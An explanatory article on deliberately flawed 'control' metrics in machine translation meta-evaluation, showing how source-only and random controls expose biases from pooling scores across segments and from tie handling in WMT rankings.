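# Deliberately flawed metrics as controls: testing whether a ranking of evaluators rewards the wrong things

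## What is a control metric, and why would anyone build a broken one?

A control metric is an automatic evaluator with a deliberate defect. Researchers include it in a ranking of evaluators to test the ranking itself. For example, an evaluator that never sees the text it scores should rank near the bottom. If it ranks near the top, the ranking is flawed, or at least people's interpretation of it is. Most of the work on such controls comes from machine translation, where researchers have run a regular competition between automatic evaluators since 2008.

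### Systems, metrics and meta-evaluations

The German sentence "Der Zug nach Bonn fällt heute aus" means that today's train to Bonn will not run. The left-hand column below shows how three translation systems put it into English. A metric is a program that scores each translation. A meta-evaluation then scores the metric, usually by comparing its scores with those people gave the same translations. All the scores here are invented.

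| Translation | Human score (0–100) | Metric that reads the German and the English | Metric that reads only the English |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train to Bonn is cancelled today. | 95 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| The train to Bonn falls out today. | 55 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| The train to Bonn leaves today. | 20 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

The metric in the last column is a control metric. It detects that "falls out" is odd English but cannot detect that "leaves" reverses the message's meaning, so it gives the worst translation the same score as the best.

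A meta-evaluation ranks metrics by a statistic called a ranking measure (papers often call it a meta-metric). A common choice is the Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the relation between two lists of numbers follows a straight line. It is 1 when the metric's scores rise in step with the human scores, 0 when there is no straight-line relation, and −1 when one list falls steadily as the other rises. Units don't matter, so a metric that runs from 0 to 1 can be compared with human scores that run to 100. In the example, the correlation is above 0.99 for the metric that reads both languages and about 0.04 for the control, which correctly places the control last.

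Real meta-evaluations are much bigger. The main one, at the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), judges metrics at two levels. At the segment level, a metric scores every translation of every segment (a sentence or a paragraph) and is judged on whether it can tell better translations from worse ones. At the system level, each translation system gets one score, typically the average over everything it translated, and the metric is judged on whether it puts the systems in the right order. A metric can be good at one level and poor at the other, so the level that matters depends on the use. Someone choosing which of two systems to buy cares about the system level, while someone who wants to catch bad sentences before they go out to customers cares about the segment level.

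Metrics also differ in their inputs. Reference-based metrics compare a translation with a reference, a professional human translation of the same text. The best known, BLEU, counts the short word sequences that the two share. Reference-free metrics compare the translation with the source text instead, a task also called quality estimation.

Many of the stronger metrics of both kinds are learned. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) describes learned metrics as classifiers that imitate human quality judgments. Developers train a neural network on a large number of translations that people have scored, adjusting it until its own scores come close to theirs. COMET, which reads source, translation and reference, is a standard example. A network trained this way can learn shortcuts, which are features that predict human scores without being part of quality. For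 example, long sentences give a translator more chances to make mistakes, so they may get lower human scores on average, and the network can then improve its predictions by using sentence length.

### Where the human scores come from

Everything above depends on the human scores, which can be collected in several ways. In direct assessment, an annotator reads a translation and gives it one number from 0 to 100. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an expert marks each faulty stretch of text and labels it with a category and a severity, and a formula turns the marks into a score. *Results of WMT23 Metrics Shared Task* (Freitag, Mathur and colleagues, 2023) ranks metrics using a version of MQM in which most major errors add 5 points and most minor ones add 1. "The train to Bonn leaves today" would presumably get 5 points for its verb. A minor punctuation slip adds 0.1 and a passage too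 garbled to analyse adds 25, so lower totals are better.

Error Span Annotation (ESA) is a less laborious compromise. Annotators still mark faulty stretches as minor or major, but they skip the categories and finish with an overall score from 0 to 100. In the newest variant, *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), annotators see several translations of the same document side by side. When professional translators scored English-to-Japanese output this way, showing three translations at once cut the average time per segment from 77.8 seconds to 53.7, and the average gap between two annotators' scores for the same translation from 20 points to 17. WMT (2026) then used scores from this protocol as the gold standard for its latest competition between metrics. *In the Blind* (2026) counts 561,481 marked errors across 48 translation systems in the resulting data.

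Seventeen points out of a hundred is still a lot. The human score of 55 in the train example might well have been 40 or 70 with a different annotator. In the three-translation condition, even when the same annotator scored a translation twice, the two scores differed by about 10 points on average. So a flawless metric would not reach a correlation of 1 with such scores, and nobody knows exactly how high it would get.

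### A ranking without an answer key

When a metric scores a translation wrongly, human scores can expose the mistake. The measures used to rank metrics can't be checked this way, because nobody has a list of metrics in their true order of merit. Freitag and colleagues acknowledge that there are many ways to measure correlation, with different strengths and weaknesses, and that it is often unclear which is best in a given setting.

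Their own results for English to German show how much the choice can matter. The metric prismSrc uses the probability that a multilingual translation model assigns to a translation, given its source. MRE-Score is a trained network that takes the source, reference and translation together as input. By segment-level Pearson correlation, prismSrc scores much higher, 0.425 to 0.111. But WMT also used acc_eq, the share of translation pairs that a metric orders as humans do, including correctly predicted ties. MRE-Score is ahead by that measure, 0.530 to 0.426. The translations, human judgments and metric scores were the same both times. The two statistics measure somewhat different things, so both could be correct. Still, they rank the two metrics in opposite orders, and it is not obvious that collecting more human scores would settle which is better at evaluating translations.

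Even if ranking measures agreed with one another, they could share the same flaw. Suppose human scores tend to fall as sentences get longer, and every available measure rewards any metric whose scores fall in the same way. All the measures would then overrate those metrics.

A control metric gets around this problem because we know beforehand where it should rank relative to serious metrics. It is hard to say whether COMET deserves to rank above another serious metric, but a program that has never read the translations clearly should not rank above COMET at telling good ones from bad. Similarly, if a kitchen scale reads 200 grams with an empty pan, a cook can tell it is off without a certified weight.

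This is also why the defect has to be deliberate. Plenty of metrics are weak by accident, but if one ranks surprisingly high, it may be better than people thought. That explanation is much harder to defend if the builders removed something the job requires, provided they are right about what the job requires.

One way to build a broken metric is to train it without information that the judgment needs. This makes it a partial-input control, like the English-only metric in the train example. Another is to alter a working metric in a way that should not help, for instance by adding random noise to its scores. This makes it a perturbed control, which should not rank above the original. A positive control, by contrast, is an evaluator that should rank near the top, such as a second round of human scores entered as though it came from a metric.

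WMT's organisers apply similar logic to the human scoring itself. They include professional human translations among the texts that annotators score, and Freitag and colleagues write that when a human translation doesn't rank first, the human evaluation is usually corrupt. In 2023 the human translation for Chinese to English came twelfth out of sixteen. The organisers checked and found that the annotators were right, because the translation contained many errors. The mistake was assuming that a professional translation would be good. Anyone who gets a surprising result from a control metric has to consider that they may have misjudged the control in the same way.

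### Where the idea comes from

Laboratory scientists often repeat an experiment with the key ingredient left out, to see whether the effect appears anyway. Epidemiologists, who often have to work from records instead of running experiments, adapted the practice. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) credits Marc Lipsitch and colleagues (2010) with popularising the term "negative control" in epidemiology.

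A study might find that older people who had a flu vaccine were less likely to die that winter. The vaccine may be that effective, or the people who got it may have been healthier to begin with. A flu vaccine does not directly prevent broken hips, so the researchers can repeat the analysis with broken hips as the outcome. If vaccinated people also broke fewer hips, there is much more reason to suspect they were healthier to begin with.

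According to Bots and colleagues, Lipsitch's group set two conditions for such a control. It must have no causal link with the exposure or outcome under study, and it must be open to the same sources of bias. Broken hips roughly meet these conditions, because frailty makes both a broken hip and a death in winter more likely. The number of letters in a patient's surname would meet the first condition but would be useless as a control, because it would show no effect of the vaccine however biased the study was.

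A well-known example of this in language technology dates from 2018. Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A model that sees only the hypothesis should do no better than guessing. Yet groups led by Adam Poliak and Suchin Gururangan trained such models and found that they beat simple guessing on a number of standard datasets. On one of the most popular, Gururangan's group got about two thirds of the answers right, where guessing would get one third. The people who wrote the hypotheses had left clues to the answers in their wording. For example, when asked to write a contradiction, they tended to use a negative word such as "nobody".

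Those models should have failed the test, so their passing it was evidence against the test. Benchmarks for AI agents can have the same weakness. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that only returns empty responses on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents use software tools to handle customers' requests. It passed 38% of the airline tasks, while an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%. Some of the tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the benchmark counted an empty response as success on them. In these examples, the broken system was the one being evaluated, whereas a control metric is a broken evaluator. It scores other systems' work badly in a known way, to test the procedure for ranking evaluators.

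*Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (Sun, Guzmán and Specia, 2020) was an early step from contestants to evaluators. It examined quality estimators built on pretrained language models, a carefully engineered combination of which had dominated WMT's quality estimation task in 2019. Such estimators are meant to compare a source sentence with its translation. The paper found that they could do well on the existing datasets when they read only the translation, or even only the source, which meant scoring a translation without reading it. It concluded that the field had overestimated its success, and attributed much of this to the datasets, in which the quality scores clustered at the good end.

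*PreQuEL* (2022), however, got even better results from the restricted inputs and treated them more as a discovery about translation than as a defect in the data. Some sentences are harder to translate than others, and much of that difficulty is visible in the source. Sun and colleagues had suggested using direct assessment instead of a score based on how much editing a translation needs. *PreQuEL* reports that the source alone also predicts direct assessment scores, though with somewhat more difficulty.

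There is no real contradiction here, because a sentence's difficulty helps predict how good its translation will be but not which of two translations of it is better. A dataset with only one translation per sentence can't test whether an estimator can make that comparison. The 2022 paper seems to recognize this problem, since it agrees that estimators should not ignore part of their input. It recommends using data from several translation systems, along with translations of unrelated sentences, to check that an estimator uses the source.

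In 2023 the WMT organisers added a deliberately useless evaluator, Random-sysname, to the official ranking of metrics. Its only input was the name of the translation system. Freitag and colleagues explain that it hashed the name with SHA-256, which turns any text into a repeatable but arbitrary-looking string of bytes, and used the first byte modulo 10 as the system's mean score, between 0 and 9. It then gave each of the system's translations a random score around that mean, with a standard deviation of 2. One system might therefore average 7 and another 2, regardless of the quality of their translations.

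Random-sysname finished second to last of 32 metrics, almost where it should have. The organisers sorted the metrics into nine groups by statistical significance, and it was alone in the eighth, with an overall score of 0.529. The score is this high for a metric that doesn't use the text of the translations because the organisers rescaled Pearson correlations from the range −1 to 1 onto the range 0 to 1 before averaging, so a correlation of zero counted as 0.5. The last-placed metric, prismSrc, scored 0.455, largely because it tended to rank translation systems in the wrong order; its system-level correlation for Chinese to English was −0.406.

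Random-sysname's segment-level Pearson correlations were close to zero for all three language pairs (0.064, 0.041 and 0.018). At the system level, its correlation for English to German was 0.357. But there were only a dozen systems to rank, and with so few, chance alone produces a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in four.

Random-sysname is a limited control. It sets a floor, and a metric that cannot beat it has a problem. But its scores have no connection with translation quality, and almost none with the things that might bias the ranking. They don't depend on the text of the source or the translation, so Random-sysname cannot pick up sentence length, difficulty or any other shortcut in the text. A ranking could reward these shortcuts heavily and still put it near the bottom. To catch that fault, serious metrics have to be ranked alongside a control that cannot judge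 quality properly but can learn the shortcuts, similar to the source-only estimators of Sun and colleagues. Perrella, Proietti and colleagues (2024) built controls of this kind in *Guardians of the Machine Translation Meta-Evaluation* and called them sentinel metrics.

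## How can a metric that never sees the translation outrank real ones?

Perrella and colleagues built three partial-input controls, each of which reads a single text. The translation-only control, like the English-only metric in the train example, can detect clumsy English but not a change of meaning. The source-only control predicts a translation's score from the text the system had to translate, and the reference-only control predicts it from a professional's translation of that text. These last two controls never read the translation they are scoring, so they give every translation of a segment the same score.

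A metric that never sees the translation can't distinguish a better translation from a worse one. But when Perrella and colleagues added the controls to the WMT 2023 Chinese-to-English data, the source-only control had a higher segment-level Pearson correlation with human scores than 28 of the competition's 32 metrics, including COMET and a metric built on GPT-4.

### What a source-only metric can learn

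All three controls start from XLM-RoBERTa large, a language model pretrained on many languages, which is also the starting point for the version of COMET that WMT used as a baseline. In each control, the model turns the input text into a list of numbers, and a small network with layers of 512 and 128 units turns that list into one score. Perrella and colleagues trained the controls on human scores that WMT collected from 2017 to 2022, with one pass through the direct assessments and then one through the MQM scores. They didn't train on the 2023 scores, so whatever the controls learned had to carry over to new sentences and translation systems.

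Training minimised the squared difference between the control's score and the human one, which largely determines what a source-only metric learns. In the train example, people gave 95, 55 and 20 to three translations of one German sentence. A network that reads only the German has to give all three the same score, and the score with the smallest total squared error is the average of the human scores, about 57. Over thousands of sentences, the network learns to predict the average score for translations of similar sentences, and so learns how hard a sentence is to translate.

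Length is one clue, since Perrella and colleagues found that longer translations got worse human scores on average. Length alone may be enough to beat some established metrics. Štefánik, Novotný and Sojka (2021) reported in *Regressive Ensemble for Machine Translation Quality Evaluation* that a baseline using no reference consistently beat BLEU and METEOR, two older metrics that compare translations with references. This baseline was probably a metric they entered at WMT that year, which used only the character counts of the source and the translation.

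Genre is another possible clue. The Chinese test set mixed news, user reviews and manuals, and in Freitag and colleagues' results all 15 translation systems had the fewest error points per segment on the manuals. One system, ANVITA, averaged 2.97 points on manuals and 7.15 on reviews. A network could recognise a manual from the source text alone and predict fewer errors. Perrella and colleagues also suggest the number of named entities (people, places, organisations) as a clue, since sentences full of names may be harder to translate. It is unclear which of these clues the source-only control used, or how much it relied on each.

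### Pooling and grouping

For Chinese to English, annotators scored 15 systems' translations of 1,177 segments, or 17,655 translations in total. There are three ways to turn these scores into a correlation.

Pooling, which papers call "No Grouping" or "Global", computes one correlation between the metric's scores and the human scores across all 17,655 translations. Grouping by segment computes a separate correlation among the 15 translations of each segment, then averages the 1,177 results. Grouping by system computes a correlation over the 1,177 translations from each system, then averages the 15 results.

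In WMT's early years this choice did not come up. Annotators ranked up to five translations of the same sentence against one another, so their judgments could not be used to compare translations of different sentences. Direct assessment and MQM made such comparisons possible by giving each translation its own score. According to Perrella and colleagues, WMT's organisers pooled the scores in 2021 because they thought that either kind of grouping would give only partial information. The organisers used all three methods in 2022 and went back to pooling in 2023.

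The table shows how the controls and some of the competition's metrics did on Chinese to English, with ranks in brackets. Metrics can share a rank when the difference between them is not statistically significant, so there are 24 ranks in each of the first two columns and 14 in the last.

| Metric | Pooled | Grouped by system | Grouped by segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCOMET-Ensemble | 0.650 (1) | 0.610 (1) | 0.421 (2) |
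| **Translation-only control** | 0.580 (3) | 0.578 (2) | 0.201 (11) |
| **Source-only control** | 0.540 (4) | 0.561 (3) | 0.000 (14) |
| **Reference-only control** | 0.506 (5) | 0.525 (4) | 0.000 (14) |
| GEMBA-MQM | 0.449 (7) | 0.378 (9) | 0.434 (1) |
| COMET | 0.396 (9) | 0.345 (12) | 0.364 (4) |
| BLEU | 0.119 (19) | 0.093 (20) | 0.208 (11) |
| Random-sysname | 0.018 (23) | 0.002 (23) | 0.019 (14) |

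XCOMET-Ensemble, the winner in 2023, combines three large networks trained on human scores. GEMBA-MQM prompts GPT-4 with three worked examples to mark the errors in a translation, and its developers did not train it on human scores. When the scores are pooled, GEMBA-MQM ranks below all three controls. When they are grouped by segment, it shares first place, while the source-only and reference-only controls fall to the bottom alongside Random-sysname, a metric that uses only the system's name.

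The last column has two zeros because these controls give all 15 translations of a segment the same score, which can't rise and fall with the human scores. (A correlation with a constant is undefined, but the published tables record it as 0.) Grouping by segment therefore puts these controls last, as it would any metric that ignored the translation. Their strong results in the other two columns are more surprising.

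Grouping by system helps metrics that ignore the translation slightly more than pooling does. Within one system's output, every comparison is between translations of different sentences, so a metric that predicts sentence difficulty loses little by ignoring the translations. The source-only control's correlation rises from 0.540 with pooling to 0.561 with grouping by system, probably because grouping removes the differences between the systems' average scores, which the control could not predict.

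Chinese to English is the most extreme of the three language pairs. For English to German, the source-only control's pooled correlation is 0.469, above COMET's 0.432 but below GEMBA-MQM's 0.502. For Hebrew to English it is 0.334, below COMET and GEMBA-MQM (both 0.401) but well above BLEU (0.220). The same thing happened on newer data from WMT 2024 for English to German, where the source-only control came 13th of 26 when pooled and tied for last when grouped by segment (Dilanni and Deutsch, 2025, *Don't Sweat the Small Stuff*).

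The result also depends somewhat on the type of correlation. Using Kendall's correlation, which considers only the order of the scores, reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. With pooled Chinese-to-English scores, GEMBA-MQM (0.457) then ranks ahead of the translation-only control (0.404) and the source-only control (0.397), but the source-only control still ranks above COMET (0.333) and BLEURT (0.310), another widely used learned metric.

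The comparison with COMET and BLEURT isn't entirely fair, either, because their training used mainly direct assessments, whereas the controls finished their training on MQM scores, the kind used in the 2023 ranking. Some of the source-only control's lead may reflect what it learned about which sentences attract MQM points. This hardly justifies the ranking, though, since the control learned it without access to any translation.

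### Where the correlation comes from

Dilanni and Deutsch prove that a Pearson correlation over a set of scores equals the correlation over the differences between all pairs of those scores. Pooling 17,655 translations therefore means comparing about 156 million pairs. Only 123,585 of these pairs, fewer than one in a thousand, are translations of the same segment. The rest are translations of different segments, such as a hotel review and a line from a manual. The human scores in such a pair may differ because one system translated better or because one text was easier.

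These two sources of difference can be separated exactly. Take any score's distance from the overall average and split it in two:

score − overall average = (segment average − overall average) + (score − segment average)

The first part says how the segment's translations did as a group, and the second how this translation compares with the others in its group. To get the covariance between a metric and the human scores, multiply the metric's distance from its overall average by the human score's distance from its own, then average the products over all translations. (The Pearson correlation is this covariance divided by the standard deviations of the two sets of scores.) Splitting both distances gives four products. Two of them mix a between-segment part with a within-segment part, and these add up to zero, because distances from a segment's own average always cancel out within the segment.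 That leaves

total covariance = between-segment covariance + within-segment covariance

The variance of the human scores splits in the same way. A metric can therefore reach a high pooled correlation by predicting which segments get good scores, which translations of a segment get good scores, or both, and the correlation alone doesn't show which.

In this invented example, two segments, A and B, have two translations each. The human scores are MQM points written as negative numbers, so 0 is perfect.

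| | Human score | Source-only metric | Metric that orders both pairs correctly | Metric that orders both pairs backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first translation | 0 | −1 | −5 | −2 |
| A, second translation | −2 | −1 | −7 | 0 |
| B, first translation | −10 | −11 | −5 | −12 |
| B, second translation | −12 | −11 | −7 | −10 |
| **Pooled correlation** | | 0.98 | 0.20 | 0.92 |
| **Grouped by segment** | | 0 | 1 | −1 |

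The overall human average is −6. The segment averages, −1 and −11, are each 5 away from it, so the between-segment variance is 5² = 25. Each score is 1 away from its segment's average, so the within-segment variance is 1² = 1. The total variance is 26, and about 96% of it comes from differences between segments.

The source-only metric perfectly predicts the difference between the two segments' average human scores, but it can't predict differences between translations of the same segment. Its covariance with the human scores is 25 and its standard deviation is 5, so its pooled correlation is 25 / (5 × √26), or 0.98. The next metric scores the better translation higher in both segments but gives the segments the same average. Its covariance and standard deviation are both 1, so its pooled correlation is 1 / √26, or 0.20. Grouping by segment reverses the ranking, with the source-only metric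 getting 0 and the other metric getting 1.

The metric in the last column is worse because it scores the poorer translation higher both times, so anyone using it to choose between translations would pick the wrong one. Its pooled correlation is still (25 − 1) / 26, or 0.92, because its scores track the difficulty of the segments.

### A ceiling for source-only metrics

The same arithmetic gives a limit on how well any source-only metric can do when scores are pooled. Its scores don't vary within a segment, so its within-segment covariance is zero and only the between-segment part is left. Dividing that part by the two standard deviations gives

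pooled correlation = (correlation with the segments' average human scores) × √(between-segment share of human variance)

The first factor can't be greater than 1, so a source-only metric's pooled correlation can't exceed the square root of the share of variance in human scores that lies between segments. In the example, that ceiling is √(25/26), or about 0.98, and the source-only metric reaches it because it predicts the segment averages perfectly.

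The source-only control reached 0.540 on Chinese to English, so by the same formula at least 29% of the variance in the human scores must lie between segments (0.540² is about 0.29). The minimum is 22% for English to German and 11% for Hebrew to English. A larger share of variance between segments may be much of the reason the controls did best on Chinese, though they may also have been better at predicting difficulty there.

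The 29% is a minimum, and the real share is probably much higher. It would be exactly 29% only if the control predicted every segment's average perfectly, which is implausible for a network whose only input is the source text. If the control's correlation with the segment averages were 0.7, for example, the share would be about 60%.

Metrics with the opposite defect also have a ceiling. A metric that compared translations of the same segment flawlessly but gave every segment the same average could not score above the square root of the within-segment share of the variance. If 60% of the variance lay between segments, that ceiling would be about 0.63. XCOMET-Ensemble scored 0.650. In a pooled ranking, the flawless metric could therefore place below XCOMET-Ensemble because its scores did not reflect how hard each segment was.

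### Which real metrics gain from pooling

Perrella and colleagues conclude that pooling favours metrics trained to imitate human scores. In the Chinese-to-English results, the four metrics that beat the source-only control are all large trained networks, and their scores correlate strongly with the control's. GEMBA-MQM, which had no such training, scores almost the same pooled (0.449) as grouped by segment (0.434), while XCOMET-Ensemble falls from 0.650 to 0.421. Perrella and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 is less likely to use these shortcuts because it wasn't fine-tuned on human scores of translations. That is plausible, but GEMBA-MQM differs from the trained metrics in many other ways, including the size and type of the underlying model.

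Training is only part of the explanation. Mbr-metricx-qe shares first place with GEMBA-MQM when scores are grouped by segment, but is only sixth when they are pooled. It generates its own translations of the source text and uses a trained metric to compare the candidate with them. So a metric that uses a trained network can still be better at comparing translations of the same sentence than its pooled rank suggests.

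Pooling lowers the correlation most for metrics that count overlaps with a reference. The correlation for chrF, which compares short sequences of characters, is 0.063 when pooled and 0.263 when grouped by segment. For eBLEU, which matches words by similarity of meaning, the figures are −0.084 and 0.219. One likely reason is that overlap depends heavily on how many good translations a sentence has. If there is only one natural translation, even a mediocre system may match most of it, whereas an excellent translation of a more open-ended sentence may share few words with the reference. This makes the scores hard to compare across sentences, but they can still help identify the better translation of a given sentence.

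Grouping, rather than the difference between a correlation and an accuracy, also explains most of the disagreement over whether prismSrc or MRE-Score is better for English to German. Pooled Pearson correlation put prismSrc far ahead, but acc_eq put it behind. WMT had pooled the scores across segments for the Pearson correlation, whereas it computed acc_eq segment by segment. When Perrella and colleagues grouped the Pearson correlation by segment too, MRE-Score came out ahead, 0.376 to 0.102.

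This result also fits with prismSrc's poor record at the system level, which Freitag and colleagues had noted was at odds with its moderate segment-level correlation. The contrast is much less odd if that correlation came mostly from differences between segments. Every system translates the same segments, so differences in their difficulty don't help a metric rank the systems.

### The official average

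For its 2023 segment-level results, WMT computed both a pooled Pearson correlation and acc_eq for each metric on each of three language pairs, giving six numbers per metric. Perrella and colleagues averaged these six in the official way and included the controls in the resulting ranking.

The translation-only control came 10th with an average of 0.626, ahead of COMET and BLEURT, which came 13th and 14th, both with 0.622. The source-only and reference-only controls came 32nd and 33rd of 35, ahead of only eBLEU and Random-sysname. They ranked low because of acc_eq, where they get credit only when the human scores are tied, since they predict a tie between every two translations of a segment. The source-only control's acc_eq for Chinese to English was 0.240, the share of pairs that human annotators had scored equally.

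The official mixture protected the ranking against a metric that ignored the translation, but much less against one that read only the translation. The translation-only control was behind COMET on acc_eq for all three language pairs, but it made up the difference with its pooled correlations for Chinese and German. Replacing only the three pooled correlations in the average with the grouped ones that Perrella and colleagues published moves the control from 10th to 28th, just above eBLEU and BLEU.

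Even so, the translation-only control doesn't fall to the bottom, and we shouldn't expect it to, because some translations of a sentence are more fluent than others and annotators penalise bad grammar. For English to German, its correlation is still 0.396 when grouped by segment, well above BLEU's 0.310, although BLEU compares the translation with a reference. The German test set used whole paragraphs, which may give a metric more chances to find clumsy phrasing. For Hebrew to English, the control's correlation is only 0.104.

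It's hard to say how much of the 0.396 comes from legitimate judgment of fluency. Grouping by segment removes the effect of anything that all translations of a segment share, such as the topic or the number of names in the source, but a network could still use shortcuts that differ between translations. For example, it might learn to recognise the style of translation systems that usually get good scores, and give higher scores to anything written in that style. This would also raise its correlation within segments.

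### What grouping by segment gives up

Perrella and colleagues recommend grouping by segment, but they concede that this does not test whether a metric can tell good translations from bad ones in absolute terms, regardless of the source. They think this ability should count in a meta-evaluation, and they leave developing a fairer test of it to future work.

The omission matters in practice. Suppose a company has used one system to translate 10,000 sentences and can afford to have an editor check 500. It has only one translation of each sentence, so it has to compare translations of different sentences. In the invented example, a company using the source-only metric would correctly send both translations of segment B to the editor. If it used the metric that orders both pairs correctly, it would send the worse translation of each segment, wasting half the editor's time on a translation with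 a score of −2 while one with −10 went out unchecked.

The difficulty of a sentence is useful information for the company's purpose, and the source-only control does predict human scores, with a correlation of 0.540. But that correlation doesn't show that the control judges translations better than GEMBA-MQM. A metric for the company should presumably take into account both the difficulty of the sentence and the quality of the translation, and neither a pooled correlation nor a grouped one shows how well a metric assesses each.

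The other drawback of grouping by segment is that each correlation uses less data. A pooled correlation for Chinese to English uses 17,655 translations at once. With grouping, each correlation uses 15, or only 12 for English to German. Averaging many of these correlations helps, but there is still less power to separate one metric from another. This is why the number of ranks for Chinese to English drops from 24 to 14, and why ranks from the two methods can't be compared directly. In the English-to-German results by Kendall's correlation, grouping by segment moves the translation-only control from 8th down to 17th when the metrics are simply sorted by correlation. Its rank still goes from 5th to 4th, but the grouped list has only 11 ranks, compared with 19 in the pooled list.

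Small groups also distort the weight of individual errors. Dilanni and Deutsch describe a segment in which every translation is perfect except for one with an insignificant error. Suppose 14 translations score 0 and the fifteenth scores −0.1 for a misplaced comma. The Pearson correlation doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, so the comma affects it as much as a serious error would. A metric that detects the comma error gets a correlation near 1, and one that misses it may get a correlation near 0 or below. That segment then counts as much in the average as one in which half the systems reversed the meaning of the sentence. Pooling avoids this problem because a tenth of a point is tiny compared with the differences among 17,655 translations. Dilanni and Deutsch propose Pairwise Difference Pearson, which compares only translations of the same segment but computes a single correlation over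 all the differences.

Perrella and colleagues suggest testing how stable the ranking of metrics is as the number of translation systems changes. Until someone does, small differences between grouped correlations, such as GEMBA-MQM's 0.434 and XCOMET-Ensemble's 0.421, deserve some caution, even when they are statistically significant. This caution doesn't apply to the source-only control's fall from 0.540 to zero, which would happen with any number of systems.

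## How can adding random noise to a metric improve its rank?

Grouping by segment means a ranking measure compares only translations of the same text, and many of those translations have the same human score. In the Chinese-to-English data from WMT 2023, the human scores were equal for 24% of such pairs. WMT's method of counting these ties can favour metrics that almost never give two translations the same score. To demonstrate this, Perrella and colleagues added a tiny amount of random noise to two metrics that often produce equal scores. On test data with few human ties, the noisy copies ranked above the originals.

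### Why so many scores are equal

An MQM score is a sum of a few fixed penalties. Any two translations without a marked error both get 0, and two translations with one ordinary minor error each are tied as well, whatever the errors are. Ties should therefore become more common as translation systems improve, but the rate also varies a lot from one test set to the next. Perrella and colleagues give these percentages of tied pairs in WMT's MQM data:

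| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 15 | 45 | 53 | 23 |
| Chinese–English | 17 | 30 | 42 | 24 |
| English–Russian | – | 53 | 44 | – |
| Hebrew–English | – | – | – | 43 |

The fall for English–German in 2023 may be due to the switch to whole paragraphs, since longer texts have more errors and their totals are less likely to match. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chinese–English fell too.

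Metrics also differ in how often they produce ties. COMET and XCOMET-Ensemble have continuous scores, which can take any value within a range, so they hardly ever give two different translations exactly the same score. GEMBA-MQM adds up MQM penalties, so its scores are discrete and it produces many ties. MaTESe, a trained network that marks the faulty stretches of a translation, also has discrete scores because it adds up penalties.

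When a metric ties two translations, they may be equally good, or the metric may have missed a difference. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) compared language models as judges of pairs of translations. GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.5-Flash declared far fewer ties than the weaker Gemini-2.5-Flash, and the paper interprets the weaker model's ties as a sign that it has trouble telling good translations apart. Ideally, a ranking measure would reward a metric for recognising equal quality but not for missing a real difference.

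### Counting pairs

Kendall's tau and acc_eq both start by sorting pairs of translations into five groups:

- C (concordant): the metric and the humans prefer the same translation.
- D (discordant): they prefer opposite translations.
- H: the humans tie the pair, but the metric prefers one translation.
- M: the metric ties the pair, but the humans prefer one translation.
- B: both tie the pair.

Using each letter for the number of pairs in its group, the version of Kendall's tau that WMT used in 2021 and 2022 is

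τ = (C − D) / √((C + D + H) × (C + D + M))

The first bracket counts the pairs that the metric puts in some order, and the second counts the pairs that the humans put in some order. Pairs that both of them tie appear nowhere in the formula. That hardly mattered in WMT's early years, when the organisers ignored human ties and metrics rarely produced any. By 2023 it mattered a good deal, and Daniel Deutsch, George Foster and Markus Freitag proposed a measure that gives credit for these pairs:

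acc_eq = (C + B) / (C + D + H + M + B)

This is the share of all pairs that the metric gets right.

Perrella and colleagues give an example with four translations of one segment. The human scores are 5, 3, 5 and 5, and the metric's scores are 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.4.

| Pair | Human scores | Metric's scores | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5, 3 | 0.6, 0.5 | C |
| 1 and 3 | 5, 5 | 0.6, 0.4 | H |
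| 1 and 4 | 5, 5 | 0.6, 0.4 | H |
| 2 and 3 | 3, 5 | 0.5, 0.4 | D |
| 2 and 4 | 3, 5 | 0.5, 0.4 | D |
| 3 and 4 | 5, 5 | 0.4, 0.4 | B |

Kendall's tau is (1 − 2) / √(5 × 3), or about −0.26. The metric gets two of the six pairs right, so its acc_eq is 0.33.

### Tie calibration

Without an adjustment, acc_eq would be very hard on continuous metrics. If a metric gives two perfect translations 0.8312 and 0.8311, that counts as a preference, and the metric gets no credit for a near-tie. Deutsch, Foster and Freitag therefore added a procedure called tie calibration, which chooses a threshold for each metric:

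1. Pick a candidate threshold, written ε.
2. Treat two of the metric's scores as tied if they differ by ε or less.
3. Compute acc_eq with those ties.
4. Try other thresholds, keep the one with the highest acc_eq, and report that acc_eq as the metric's result.

In the example above, a threshold of 0 leaves the result at 2/6. A threshold of 0.1 ties the three pairs whose scores differ by 0.1. The metric loses its one concordant pair and gains no correct ties, so it drops to 1/6. A threshold of 0.2 ties all six pairs, which treats all four translations as equally good. Humans tied three of those pairs, so the metric gets 3/6. Calibration therefore sets the threshold to 0.2.

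Any metric can fall back on tying every pair, so a calibrated acc_eq can't be lower than the share of pairs that humans tied. The source-only control ties every pair, so it always scores exactly that share. Random-sysname, whose scores are close to random, got the same result as the source-only control for Hebrew to English, where humans tied 43% of pairs. Both scored 0.428, presumably because calibration chose a threshold so large that all of Random-sysname's scores were tied.

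For Chinese to English, Random-sysname scored 0.381 and the source-only control scored 0.240. Humans preferred one translation over the other in 76% of the pairs, and a random guesser gets about half of those right, which gives a score of 0.38. Neither metric reads the translations, but Random-sysname scored much higher because it guessed instead of declaring ties.

English to Spanish at WMT 2024 is the opposite extreme. *GEMBA-MQM V2* (Junczys-Dowmunt, 2025) lists the results of 36 metrics for this language pair. The source-only control, which never reads the translation, scored 0.680, so humans must have tied 68% of the pairs. The best metric scored only 0.689. Without calibration, a continuous metric that put the other 32% in the right order but never produced an exact tie would have scored 0.32, less than half the control's score.

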